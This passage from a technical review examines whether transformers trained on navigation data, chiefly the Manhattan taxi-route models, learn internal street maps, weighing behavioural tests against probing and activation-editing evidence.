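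| Replace a node that the search has reached partway | no such node to replace | continues from the substitute |

Cohen's model does well on the first test. Backward chaining and merging reachable sets both need more layers for longer routes, and this model has only one layer left after gathering the edges. Yet longer routes weren't consistently harder, and during training the model improved simultaneously on all routes longer than one edge. This is evidence against search, but the small graphs weaken it. In a 10-node graph, a shortest path that visits nine nodes leaves only one node off the route, so there are few wrong turns to take.

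A preference for short routes is weaker evidence that a model follows distance. Such a model should prefer a child two edges from the goal to one four edges away, while the look-ahead check described by Ma and Sojoudi treats the two alike if both are within its horizon. But backward chaining from the goal also reaches the nearer child first, so the preference can't distinguish backward chaining from distance-following.

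Editing a vector is a more direct test, but the edit has to be selective. A model that searches also uses vectors to recognise nodes, so moving X too close to G could make it confuse the two. In Khona's model, the ideal edit would raise v_g · e_X for the chosen goal and leave v_i · e_X unchanged for every current node i. The model should then move to X wherever that is legal, without starting to make illegal moves.

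Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, carried out a larger intervention of this kind on models that recall facts. They replaced the embeddings with suitable new ones, and the MLP then retrieved new facts without further training. The embeddings must therefore have contained the facts, while the MLP had learned a general way of selecting them. A similar swap in a navigation model could test whether the map is in the embeddings and the other weights only use it.

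For models that read the graph from the prompt, the best test may be to replace edges in the middle of the route. SLN needs every edge to compute the layout, but after that it reads only the edges that touch the current node or the target. If the model uses SLN, replacing the other edges' representations after the first layer should not change its next move. Replacing those edges in the text would not distinguish the two algorithms, because both would receive a different graph.

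## Does a model that takes impossible turns lack a map of the streets?

Two research groups studied the same network, trained on routes through Manhattan, and reached opposite conclusions. Vafa and colleagues, who trained it, reconstructed a street map from the routes it produced, and the map contained many streets that couldn't exist. Beckmann and colleagues, in a preprint from September 2026, looked inside the network and found accurate representations of almost every intersection and most of the streets they tested. These measurements are compatible, but the groups disagree about whether illegal turns are evidence of a bad map.

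### Rides that no taxi took

Vafa and colleagues started with records of 15 million New York taxi rides from early 2014. The records give only the coordinates of each pickup and dropoff, so they had to construct the routes. Their first dataset contains the shortest path for each ride, 2.9 million in all. For the second, they imitated traffic by adding random amounts to the street lengths and finding the shortest path again. They repeated this 50 times, which gave 31 million routes.

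The third dataset contains 91 million rides generated without the taxi records. Each ride starts at a random intersection and follows random streets for 3 to 100 moves. The intersection where it stops becomes the "destination" that the model reads at the start of the prompt.

The model trained on shortest paths has 12 layers and 89 million parameters, and the other two have 48 layers and 1.5 billion. All three produce valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of origin and destination from their own datasets, and the shortest-path model finds the true shortest route 97% of the time. Each model's top-ranked turn is almost always legal.

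### Why legal turns weren't enough

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with perfect next-turn predictions after every possible ride must have recovered the map. Nearly perfect predictions don't guarantee a nearly correct map, because two places can allow the same next turns and differ only later. Suppose two intersections both have exits to the north and east, but a driver who goes north can then turn west only if they started at the first. Testing only the next turn would miss this difference, so distinguishing the intersections requires a longer sequence, such as "N W".

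The researchers treat the city as a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite list of states and a fixed rule for what each move does. A state here is the current intersection together with the destination. For two different states, they define a boundary: all the sequences that are legal from the first state and become illegal from the second only at their last move. "N W" belongs to the boundary in the example. The distinction test compares the true boundary with the one implied by the model's predictions:

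- recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after a ride to the first state and rejects after a ride to the second
- precision is the share of the model's boundary that really is legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

The compression test uses two different rides of equal length that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the boundary should be empty. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first ride and check whether the model also accepts them after the second, meaning that it gives each turn a probability above 1%. The pair fails if the model rejects a single turn in any of the 30.

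| Training data | Top next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but it fails the compression test on half of the pairs of routes that lead to the same state. It passes every compression test when the test covers only the next turn.

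The compression test is strict. Thirty continuations of about 80 moves contain 2,400 turns, so if mismatches occurred independently, a rate of only 3 in 10,000 would make a pair fail half the time. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one ride and 0.9% after the other also counts as a mismatch. Rare errors could therefore explain the random-walk model's score of 0.50, but probably not the shortest-path model's 0.10. When the researchers sampled 10 continuations instead of 30, the shortest-path model still scored only 0.14, whereas rare independent errors should have given about 0.46.

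Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of the models is coherent at any probability threshold they tried. That seems harsh for the random-walk model, which scores 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall at a threshold of 0.01%. The trade-off between compression and recall becomes severe only at 0.0001%, where compression rises to 0.99 but recall falls to 0.11.

### A map drawn from the model's rides

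To show what the errors imply, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and tried to draw a single map that would make all the rides possible. The intersections stay in their true places, and the algorithm follows each ride one turn at a time:

1. If the map already has a street in the stated direction, follow it.
2. Otherwise, if the intersection already has the maximum number of exits, give up on the ride.
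3. If the real city has a street in that direction, add it.
4. If it doesn't, invent one. Connect the intersection to whichever other intersection within half a mile allows the longest stretch of the remaining ride.

For the random-walk model, the resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and streets that would have to pass over others. The algorithm still couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 rides. Random pairs are harder than the pairs in the training data, and only about 80% of the model's rides between them were valid. But maps drawn from 50,000 rides between more typical pairs were also incoherent, even though over 95% of those rides were valid.

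The researchers also tested whether occasional errors in writing down turns could make a good map look equally tangled. They took valid rides and relabelled a random turn in some of them, so that the proportion of faulty rides matched the model's. The map reconstructed from these rides was much closer to the real one than the map reconstructed from the model's rides.

This control rules out one kind of error, but not the kind that Beckmann and colleagues later described. In a relabelled ride, all the other turns still follow the real route, so the algorithm can usually fix the ride by adding one short street to the true next intersection. If a model loses track of its position, the rest of its ride may fit the real streets only from a different intersection, so the algorithm has to add a longer street. A fairer control would keep the true map but sometimes move the driver to another intersection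 with the same exits.

### Detours

In the detour test, the model drives to its destination while the researchers replace some of its turns with randomly chosen legal ones, always leaving a possible route of fewer than 100 moves. The table gives the share of valid rides:

| Turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
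| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest-path rides average about 38 moves, so with 1% of turns replaced, roughly 32% of rides would include a detour. The model failed on 31%, so it seems to fail on almost every ride that includes one.

The random-walk model is far more robust. Its success rate fell substantially only when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. In a harsher test, where each replacement was the legal turn the model ranked lowest, the rate dropped to 0.51. News coverage often missed this difference. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* says the detours caused all the navigation models to fail. Quanta Magazine says performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets, but they replaced 1% of the turns, and only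 the two models trained on shortest paths collapsed.

### Intersections and streets inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues used the released weights of the random-walk model, so their results and the tangled map describe the same network. They represented each intersection by a difference-in-means direction. Of the 4,497 intersections that appeared in new rides, they could identify 99.6% with at least 90% accuracy each.

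They then tested whether the model uses this information to choose its next move. Their teleportation test takes two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same goal but need different moves to reach it. The prompt takes the taxi to X. At the last move token, the researchers edit the residual stream once, at layer 11:

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

The text still puts the taxi at X. If the model relies on the encoded position, it should now make the move that leads from T to the goal.

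It did so in 93% of the 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used the directions of random intersections. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength of the edit on these same scenes, which could inflate the result, but the test also worked on the full set of 24,877 scenes. Of 4,202 intersections, 94.0% passed in more than half of their scenes. This is strong evidence because the edit produces a particular new answer that depends on both T and the goal. However, the test covers only one move to a neighbouring goal, not planning a longer route.

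A street map also needs the connections between intersections, so Beckmann and colleagues tested for these in two ways. In the first test, they put one intersection's direction into a prompt whose other activations were averages over many rides, gave the model a move such as east, and checked which intersection's direction grew most at the next token. The correct intersection ranked first out of 4,516 for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and in the top five for 93.3%.

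The second test uses eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. Each probe takes activations from an ordinary ride and predicts which intersection a move in its direction would reach, even if the taxi goes another way. Accuracy was 89.2% on starting intersections that weren't used to fit the probes. Each probe applies the same linear map at every intersection, so the network's arrangement of intersections must reflect the streets. But this doesn't show that the network uses that arrangement.

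The first test is causal but artificial. Two smaller taxi models navigate better but do much worse on it, so Beckmann and colleagues treat passing the test as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a model stores the streets.

The most direct answer to the tangled map, with its nonexistent streets, comes from the logit lens. When the researchers passed each intersection's average activation through it, the output was exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. The model therefore has the information it needs to avoid impossible turns, provided it has identified the right intersection.

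### Keeping track of position

Working out a position from the moves is harder on a street map than on a grid, because blocks differ in length and two rides whose compass moves add up to the same total can end in different places.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the model relies on the positions it encoded at recent moves, which they call a look-back window. In rides of about 30 moves, they replaced the position information at every move token before the last token with the average for that type of move, and left the origin and destination unchanged. Accuracy in decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Erasing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions had no effect.

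| Past positions kept | Current intersection decoded |
|---|---|
| none | 14.8% |
| the most recent | 60.0% |
| the last 6 | 91.7% |
| the last 20 | 99.2% |
| all | 99.8% |

The moves were still available, so a model that worked out its position from scratch by combining them all should have done much better than 14.8%. On rides of two to four moves, accuracy without past positions was 69.2%, so the model can partly reconstruct a short ride from its origin.

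The look-back window can't be the whole procedure. The researchers read the position at layer 18, so a chain that updates it by one move per layer would cover at most about 18 moves, yet decoding is almost perfect after 30 moves. The model must also combine several moves at once, perhaps in blocks, as the permutation models do, but these experiments don't show how.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that attention lets a transformer look up past tokens at any step. Next-token training therefore does not specifically train it to summarise the whole past in each new state. The taxi model's dependence on several old positions is consistent with this.

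### A compass for the goal

A model that represents its position and the legal turns still has to select one of those turns. Training on random walks probably makes it slightly more likely to select turns towards the destination, since each training walk ends at its own destination.

To find the signal behind this preference, Beckmann and colleagues removed each intersection's own average from the activations and sorted what was left into 16 groups by the compass bearing of the goal. If μ_b is the average activation in group b and θ_b is its bearing, two directions define the compass:

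v_cos = Σ_b cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ_b sin(θ_b) μ_b

The angle of an activation in this plane gives the bearing of the goal, with a median error of 18.1° on new rides. When the researchers fixed this angle to a chosen bearing for up to 12 moves, the taxi's overall direction of travel was typically within about 18° of that bearing.

They then removed the plane from the residual stream and let the model drive for up to 128 moves:

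| Shortest distance to the goal | 3–6 moves | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, compass intact | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Reaches the goal, compass removed | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
| Moves that stay legal, compass removed | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Removing a random plane made almost no difference. A taxi that wanders for 128 moves will sometimes pass a nearby goal by chance, so the remaining successes don't necessarily mean that the model has a second way to find the goal.

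In the position code, an intersection's direction gives legal moves a logit of about +12 and illegal ones about −4, but it hardly favours moves towards the goal. The compass supplies that preference. This combination resembles the two-part score in Khona's model, except that a compass bearing ignores how the streets connect.

Another direction controls how much the taxi meanders. The rides that ended at the goal were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest route. When the researchers pushed the model's activations along this direction, that average dropped to 1.26, while the share of rides ending at the goal fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%. A model trained only on random walks could therefore take fairly direct routes after one change to its activations, which would be difficult without a good map.

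### How an accurate map leads to illegal turns

Beckmann and colleagues studied the failures in what they call the stress test, which uses rides between random pairs of intersections, like those used to draw the tangled map. The model stays on real streets in 91.5% of these rides. The origin and destination are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data, so the taxi is often still far from its goal late in the ride. States where the taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 to go make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of stress rides, but they account for 57.4% of the illegal moves.

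In this region, the position signal is weak. Let w be the strength of the activation along the true intersection's direction. If another intersection's direction has a cosine of c with the true one, interference reduces the true intersection's lead to

(1 − c) × w

On average, an intersection and its nearest neighbour in this space have a cosine of 0.668. At a fairly typical w of 450, the lead is therefore 149, but at a w of 200 it is only 66. Noise along other intersections' directions is typically around 50, so it is much more likely to put the wrong intersection ahead when w is 200. Beckmann and colleagues call this error a slip.

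The signal is weaker when the destination is far away and when the model assigns low probability to the route so far. Changing only the destination token from a nearby intersection to a distant one weakened it in 86.5% of cases. The researchers don't know what purpose this serves. It also complicates their account, because a code for position alone shouldn't depend on the destination.

Slips occur at about 1.5% of steps in the stress test, but most do no visible harm because the network places intersections with the same legal moves close together, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. For 61.0% of intersections, the nearest neighbour in the activation space has exactly the same legal moves. A model that confuses the two will still make a legal turn, and it can then use recent positions in the look-back window to correct the mistake. About two-thirds of slips disappear within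 five moves.

The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves from the stress test by the state of the network just before each one:

| Type | State before the illegal move | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | an unrelated wrong intersection is strongest | 28.7% |
| Fatal slip | a wrong intersection with a similar direction is strongest | 24.7% |
| Silent slip | the true intersection is strongest, but another active one allows the move | 23.9% |
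| Give-up | a signal for stopping early is active | 16.2% |
| Unlucky draw | illegal moves had a total probability below 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Unclassified | none of these | 0.5% |

The evidence for silent slips is weaker than it looks in the table. An illegal move counts as one if it would be legal at at least one of the 12 most active wrong intersections. But a single random intersection allows the move in 32% of cases, so 12 random ones would almost always include one that does. The most active wrong intersection is better evidence, because it alone allows the move in 55% of cases. That is well above chance, but it leaves many of the illegal moves unexplained.

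Interventions support the rest of the account. The researchers took 400 states late in rides where the position was clear and pushed the model towards a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. With the strongest push, the model's top-ranked move became illegal in 48% of cases, and each of these moves was legal at the wrong intersection. A random push caused illegal moves in 12% of cases.

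The same mechanism explains much of the detour result. A single forced turn doesn't noticeably weaken the position signal. Many forced turns in a row take the taxi far from its goal along an unlikely route, and both the distance and the unlikely route weaken the signal.

It also accounts for many failures on the compression test. In a sample of 146 pairs of rides, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection from the model after both rides in every pair, including the 94 that failed. The model had represented the two rides as reaching the same place, and its errors came later. To check this, they kept 60 pairs of rides fixed and moved only the goal. The compression score was 0.983 when the goal was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away.

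### Restoring the position

If the model has the right map but loses its place, it should drive better when someone keeps supplying its position. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's direction at layer 11 after every move and repeated all three tests:

| Test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Successful rides with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
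| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

All three scores improved, but the repair removed most of the failures only in the first test, which counts illegal moves alone. A ride can also fail because the model stops in the wrong place or never arrives. In a separate set of 3,000 long-distance rides, about 80% stopped at the goal and 13% stopped elsewhere or ran out of moves.

The researchers took the true position from the real map, so the edit gives the model information it may have lost. This is a fair test of whether the rest of the network can use a correct position. It doesn't show that the remaining failures have the same cause. Better edits might remove more of them, but so far most failures on the detour and compression tests persist even when the network receives its true position at every move.

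### What the two groups can claim

Vafa and colleagues say a model recovers the map if it accepts every legal sequence of turns and no others. The random-walk model doesn't meet this definition, and Beckmann and colleagues don't claim that it does. But their evidence suggests that it is wrong to infer a faulty internal map from this model's faulty rides. That inference may be right for the two models trained on shortest paths, where the same methods found a reliable position code for fewer than a fifth of the intersections.

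The disagreement is partly about what "world model" should mean. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review for economists, notes that there is no agreed standard for evaluating world models and that different methods can lead to different conclusions.

Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the preprint as of early October 2026, but their 2025 paper with the Othello experiments, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, makes two points they might raise as objections. They argue that internal mechanisms may not reflect how a model behaves on new data, and that a probe can't show which of several decodable descriptions the model uses. The teleportation test largely answers the second objection, but the first still applies because unfamiliar rides are where the taxi model fails.

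Their alternative is to test what a model learns easily. They assign each state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few examples, and check its answers on new inputs. The model should give the same answer for inputs that lead to the same state, and often different answers for inputs that lead to different states. Applied to the taxi model, this test would show whether affordance packing makes it confuse intersections with the same exits when it learns a new task, much as the Othello models seemed to confuse boards with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues have shown that the intersections remain distinguishable, but they have not shown that the model would distinguish them in a new task.

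A wrong turn is equally harmful to someone following the directions whether the model's map or its position was at fault, so behavioural tests are the more relevant measure for that person. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses them, judging its training methods by compression, distinction and detours on the same taxi data. But compression alone can mislead, because a model can give the same bad directions for two rides. Early in the training of a smaller taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.404 when fewer than 2% of its stress rides stayed on real streets.

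The internal analysis is more useful for deciding how to fix a model. If the map were wrong, the model would have to relearn the streets, but if the model loses track of its position, training on longer rides to distant goals might be enough. But the analysis depends on a small, fully known world in which every move has a fixed result. Researchers can average the activations over many visits to each of about 4,500 intersections, which would be impossible in a world with more states than they could list.

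A purely behavioural experiment could also help separate the two explanations. Every ten moves, researchers could start a new prompt with the taxi's current intersection as the origin and the same destination. Most of the illegal turns should disappear if the model represents the streets correctly but loses track of the taxi's position, whereas they should continue if it represents the streets incorrectly.

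## What decides which algorithm a model learns?

The taxi model trained on random walks has an accurate street map, while a network of the same size trained on other routes through the same city seems to lack one. The obvious explanation is the training data, but the models in these case studies also differ in training objective, size and length of training, often in several of these at once.

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on five taxi models. The last one had an extra training objective, next-latent prediction, explained below.

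| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks | Random walks, small | Random walks, small, next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers × width | 12 × 768 | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 1,600 | 48 × 384 | 48 × 384 |
| Tokens processed in training | not reported | 8.4 billion | 4.7 billion | 28.4 billion | 28.4 billion |
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
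| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Next intersection read by street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° | 17.3° | 17.6° |
| Stress rides that stay on real streets | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
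| Successful rides with detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |

### Random walks and shortest paths

The two large models are the best pair for judging the effect of the data. They have the same architecture and batch size, and the noisy-shortest-path model processed almost twice as many tokens, so too little training is an unlikely explanation for its poor map. The rides are also about equally long, averaging about 54 tokens for the noisy shortest paths and 52 for the random walks (total tokens divided by number of rides).

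The two models' training also differed in ways other than how much the routes wander. The random-walk model was trained on each of its rides once, while the other was trained on a third as many rides, five times each. The other model's rides also start and end only where real taxi passengers' rides did, so some parts of the city may come up rarely. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of dataset matters a great deal, but not which property of the dataset is responsible. A better test would keep the number of rides and the pairs of origin and destination fixed, and change only how much the routes wander.

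The important property is probably whether the routes wander. On a random walk, almost any exit can come next, so the best prediction is close to a list of the exits at the exact intersection. On a shortest path, the direction of the goal and the last few turns already narrow down the next turn, so a rough position may be enough. The compass results fit this explanation, since both shortest-path models learn the direction to the goal and use it. Steering them towards a chosen bearing works nearly as well as in the random-walk models, with a typical error of about 25°, compared with 90° for a random direction.

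The table probably understates how much they learn about position. In a separate experiment on the smaller shortest-path model, a linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for difference-in-means directions, so averaging missed much of the information that was there. However, editing the position along the probe's directions worked in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for difference-in-means edits. The score for legal moves may also be too low, because it counts an exit only if the model gives it a probability above 3%. An exit that shortest routes seldom use can therefore count as missing even if the model has learned that the street exists.

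The shortest-path models appear to have a less regular position code than the random-walk models. Beckmann and colleagues fitted probes for the current position on three-quarters of the intersections and tested them on the rest. The probes were correct more than 99% of the time in the random-walk models, but only 50.3% and 33.2% of the time in the two shortest-path models. Baumgartner's 4×4 grid models showed a similar contrast, though their training differed in more ways.

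### Space, or only what the next step requires?

If the data shapes the model's map through the predictions the model has to make, the model might represent only what it needs for the next prediction, and not space itself. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* tests this on walks where the ideal prediction is known exactly.

Each walk starts at (0, 0), takes 20 moves on an unbounded grid and must finish at a fixed place. All such complete paths are equally likely. The models read at most the first eight moves. In one version the walker returns to its start, in another it ends at either (−4, 0) or (4, 0), and in a third it returns to its start but must avoid four obstacles.

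In the first version, let u = x + y and v = x − y, and let τ be the number of moves left. Every move changes both u and v by +1 or −1. If those changes are Δu and Δv, the probability of the move is

P = ¼ (1 − Δu · u/τ)(1 − Δv · v/τ)

Suppose the walker is at (2, 0) after four moves, so u = v = 2 and τ = 16. It goes back west with probability 0.32, north or south with probability 0.25 each, and further east with probability 0.19.

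This prediction needs only u/τ and v/τ, which contain less information than the walker's position and the time. At (0, 0), for example, all four moves have a probability of 0.25 whether the walker has taken two moves or eight. The other two versions need three numbers. The researchers could therefore compare two candidates: the few numbers that determine the next move's probabilities, and the full state of the walk, which they wrote as x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of moves so far.

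They fitted ordinary probes, which predict the candidate from the activations, and reverse probes, which predict the activations from the candidate and so show how much else the activations contain. Right after the first attention block, the three numbers of the full state accounted for 86% to 99% of the variance in activations with dozens of dimensions. Near the output, probes recovered the numbers that determine the next step almost perfectly, but this was inevitable because the model's logits are a linear function of the activations there.

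In the first stage, an attention head spreads its weight almost evenly over all the moves so far and averages what it copies from them. The trained model has opposite vectors for west and east, and for north and south, so opposite moves cancel and the average is the walker's displacement divided by t. After EAST, EAST, NORTH, EAST, the average is (3, 1)/4. The head also copies a part that depends only on each move's place in the list, and the average of these parts indicates the time. An untrained head that averaged its inputs would also make x/t decodable, so the reverse probe and the opposite vectors are better evidence than the fact that x/t can be decoded.

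The clearest test is at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), where obstacles block both sideways moves and leave north and south equally likely. The next-step predictions at these three places are identical, but the activations after attention still follow the full state, which differs between them. In the one-layer models, this extra information can't help with later predictions, because those activations don't feed into the computation at later tokens. It seems to be a by-product of an efficient way of computing the next-step prediction.

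These models therefore represent space first and the required prediction afterwards. Their representation of space was nearly the same whatever the walks required. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical geometry, most models trained on different versions of the walks scored 0.95 to 0.97 after attention. Similarity dropped sharply after the MLP layer, in one comparison from 0.82 to 0.43.

Architecture also matters. The researchers trained 60 recurrent networks, which process one move at a time, on the same walks. The networks reached essentially the same accuracy, but the full state accounted for only 48% to 79% of the variance in their activations. The objective determined the best prediction but not how to represent the walk.

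All of this evidence comes from probes and analysing the attention head, not from editing the encoded position. The result also depends on position being a simple sum of moves, which it isn't on a street map, so a taxi model can't get its map as easily.

### Training a model to predict its own next state

Next-token training rewards only the next prediction. Teoh and colleagues add a second task. A small auxiliary network receives the transformer's final-layer vector hₜ and the next token, and has to predict the transformer's next vector, hₜ₊₁. By feeding its own predictions back in, it can continue for d steps. The loss is

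L = L_token + λ₁ · (1/d) Σᵢ SmoothL1(hₜ₊ᵢ, ĥₜ₊ᵢ) + λ₂ L_KL

where ĥ is a predicted vector, SmoothL1 measures its distance from the real one, and the sum covers steps 1 to d. The last term compares the next-token probabilities that the predicted and real vectors give. Training treats the real vectors as fixed targets, which discourages the transformer from making all its vectors alike so that they are easy to predict. After training, the auxiliary network is no longer needed.

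This might help with pairs of intersections like the one in the distinction test, which have the same exits but allow different turns after a move north. The model could give both intersections the same vector and still predict the next turn. But the auxiliary network would then receive the same input for a move north from either intersection, and would have to predict two different vectors because the legal moves afterward differ. Training therefore pushes the vectors for the two intersections apart.

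Teoh and colleagues prove that if the model makes both kinds of prediction perfectly, each vector contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future. They call such a vector a belief state. The proof allows two routes to the same intersection to have different vectors, because a vector that also records the route is still a belief state.

In the taxi experiment, Beckmann and colleagues used d = 8 and trained models with and without the extra task on the same random walks, for the same six passes. This is the cleanest comparison in the table of taxi models. Street probes scored 81.9% without the extra task and 94.8% with it. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because a second model of the same design, also trained without the extra task, scored 82.6%.

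By contrast, top-five accuracy on the street-steering test fell from 39.7% to 17.5%. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse map, because in Beckmann and colleagues' own training run, the same score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% between updates 30,000 and 300,000 while the street probes and the model's navigation both improved.

The gain in behaviour is less certain. The share of successful rides rose from 85% to 95% in a test by Teoh and colleagues that replaced 75% of turns with random legal ones. It rose only from 77.5% to 78.5% in a harsher test by Beckmann and colleagues, which forced the legal turn the model ranked lowest. With a thousand rides per model, chance alone would often produce a one-point difference.

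The better map seems to have helped so little because the extra task mainly removed position errors that would have done little harm. In the stress test, the next-latent model slips to a wrong intersection at 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% without the extra task. But it recovers within five moves from only 77% of these errors, compared with 91%. Both models therefore make about 0.05 errors per 100 steps that they don't recover from within five moves.

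Teoh and colleagues also compared next-latent prediction with other ways of predicting further ahead:

| Training objective | Valid rides | Compression | Rides with random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several future tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and next latent state | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

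The model trained to predict several tokens separately handled detours as well as the next-latent model, so that benefit doesn't require predicting internal states. Only the next-latent model improved on compression. The joint method, which gives the model the true intermediate tokens when it predicts a later one, made compression much worse, so training a model to predict further ahead doesn't guarantee a better map.

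The clearest success was on path-star graphs, where ordinary next-token training fails to learn the first step. Averaged over five training runs, next-latent prediction solved nearly all the graphs at each of three sizes, the largest with seven arms of six nodes. Each of the other objectives failed on at least one size. Teoh and colleagues set d so that the goal lay within reach of the first step, which gives that step a training signal it would otherwise lack.

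The extra task can't remove the limits of a fixed number of layers. On permutations of five objects, a two-layer transformer trained with this task on lists of 12 moves didn't generalise to longer lists. Unlike the transformer, the auxiliary network had learned to update a state one move at a time. When run alone after the first move, it remained more than 95% accurate up to 36 moves.

### Does a smaller network navigate better?

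The small random-walk model (about 85 million parameters) navigates better than the large one (1.5 billion), but its map is no better. The two models encode intersections about equally well, and the large one does better on teleportation and street probes. Beckmann and colleagues take this as evidence that learning a good map and using it reliably are separate achievements.

It isn't evidence that small networks navigate better, because the small model trained on six times as many tokens. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own run of the small design allows a rough correction. If their batches were full, one pass through the data, which is all the large model had, took about 72,000 updates. The nearest measurements are:

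| | Small model, 45,000 updates | Large model, one pass | Small model, 300,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides on real streets | 87.0% | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| Successful rides with detours | 59.5% | 63.1% | 77.0% |

The large model scores between the two, about where the small model would probably have scored after one pass. Longer training could therefore explain the whole advantage.

The small model has a narrower residual stream, but its intersections are hardly closer together, so there is little reason to expect more interference. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 47.1° in the small model and 48.1° in the large one. The position code needs fewer than 250 dimensions in both models, so the small model's 384 are enough. Position is easiest to read out at layer 40 in the small model and at layer 18 in the large one. Beckmann and colleagues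 suggest that the narrow model spreads its computation over more layers, though the difference in training could also play a part.

Both networks have 48 layers, so comparing them can't show the effect of depth. The best evidence on that is still the comparison by Rambaud and colleagues, in which ordinary transformers tracked position much better with four layers than with one.

### What appears first

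The same training run shows when each ability developed:

| Updates | Exact legal moves | Goal compass error | Intersections decoded, at least 50% accuracy | Intersections decoded, at least 90% accuracy | Street probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 20.4% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |
| 3,000 | 98.0% | 20.5° | 80.4% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
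| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 99.6% | 71.1% | 59.4% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 100% | 97.6% | 74.9% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 100% | 99.6% | 82.6% |

The model learned legal moves and the direction to the goal first, then precise location, and was still improving on the connections between intersections when training ended. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that it first groups intersections by their legal moves and then separates them within each group. In support of this, 98.3% of intersections had representations that pointed closest to the average direction for their own legal moves after 10,000 updates. That was the peak, and the share then fell to 89.0% as the directions spread out.

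This order makes sense for next-token training, which rewards a model for predicting legal turns before it can tell apart two intersections with the same exits. But the test for legal moves was also easier than the test for location, because the researchers read legal moves from each intersection's average activation, in which errors from individual visits cancel out, and read location from single visits. The averaging helps explain how the model could have the right legal moves for 86.8% of intersections after 1,500 updates while only 3.3% of its stress rides stayed on real streets. With the easier 50% threshold for location, the gap narrows but the order stays the same. The researchers also chose the layer for each test from the finished model, so they could have missed an ability that began in another layer.

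The maze models improved more suddenly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues fitted their wall probes at successive points in training and found that the larger model's map became easier to read at the times when its maze-solving improved most sharply. They connect this with grokking, an abrupt improvement on new examples during training, and call their evidence "suggestive but incomplete". A third change, such as the model getting better at gathering connections from the text, could have improved both the map and the paths.

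Some models solved mazes well without a readable map, which further weakens the link between the two, although the very best models had one. Among five accurate models with a readable map, the probes worked best at layer 2 in four models and at layer 3 in the fifth. Weaker models often developed a map in later layers, and that map never exceeded 80% accuracy. Width and training time were the only settings that seemed related to performance, and only weakly.

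The smaller of the two main maze models never developed a clear linear map, but the reason can't be isolated because the models differed in several ways. The smaller one had half as many layers and half the width, and it trained only on mazes without forks. It also learned to predict the whole text, including the randomly ordered connections, while the larger model learned to predict only the path.

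### Which comparisons isolate a cause?

| Proposed cause | Models compared | Other differences | Training runs |
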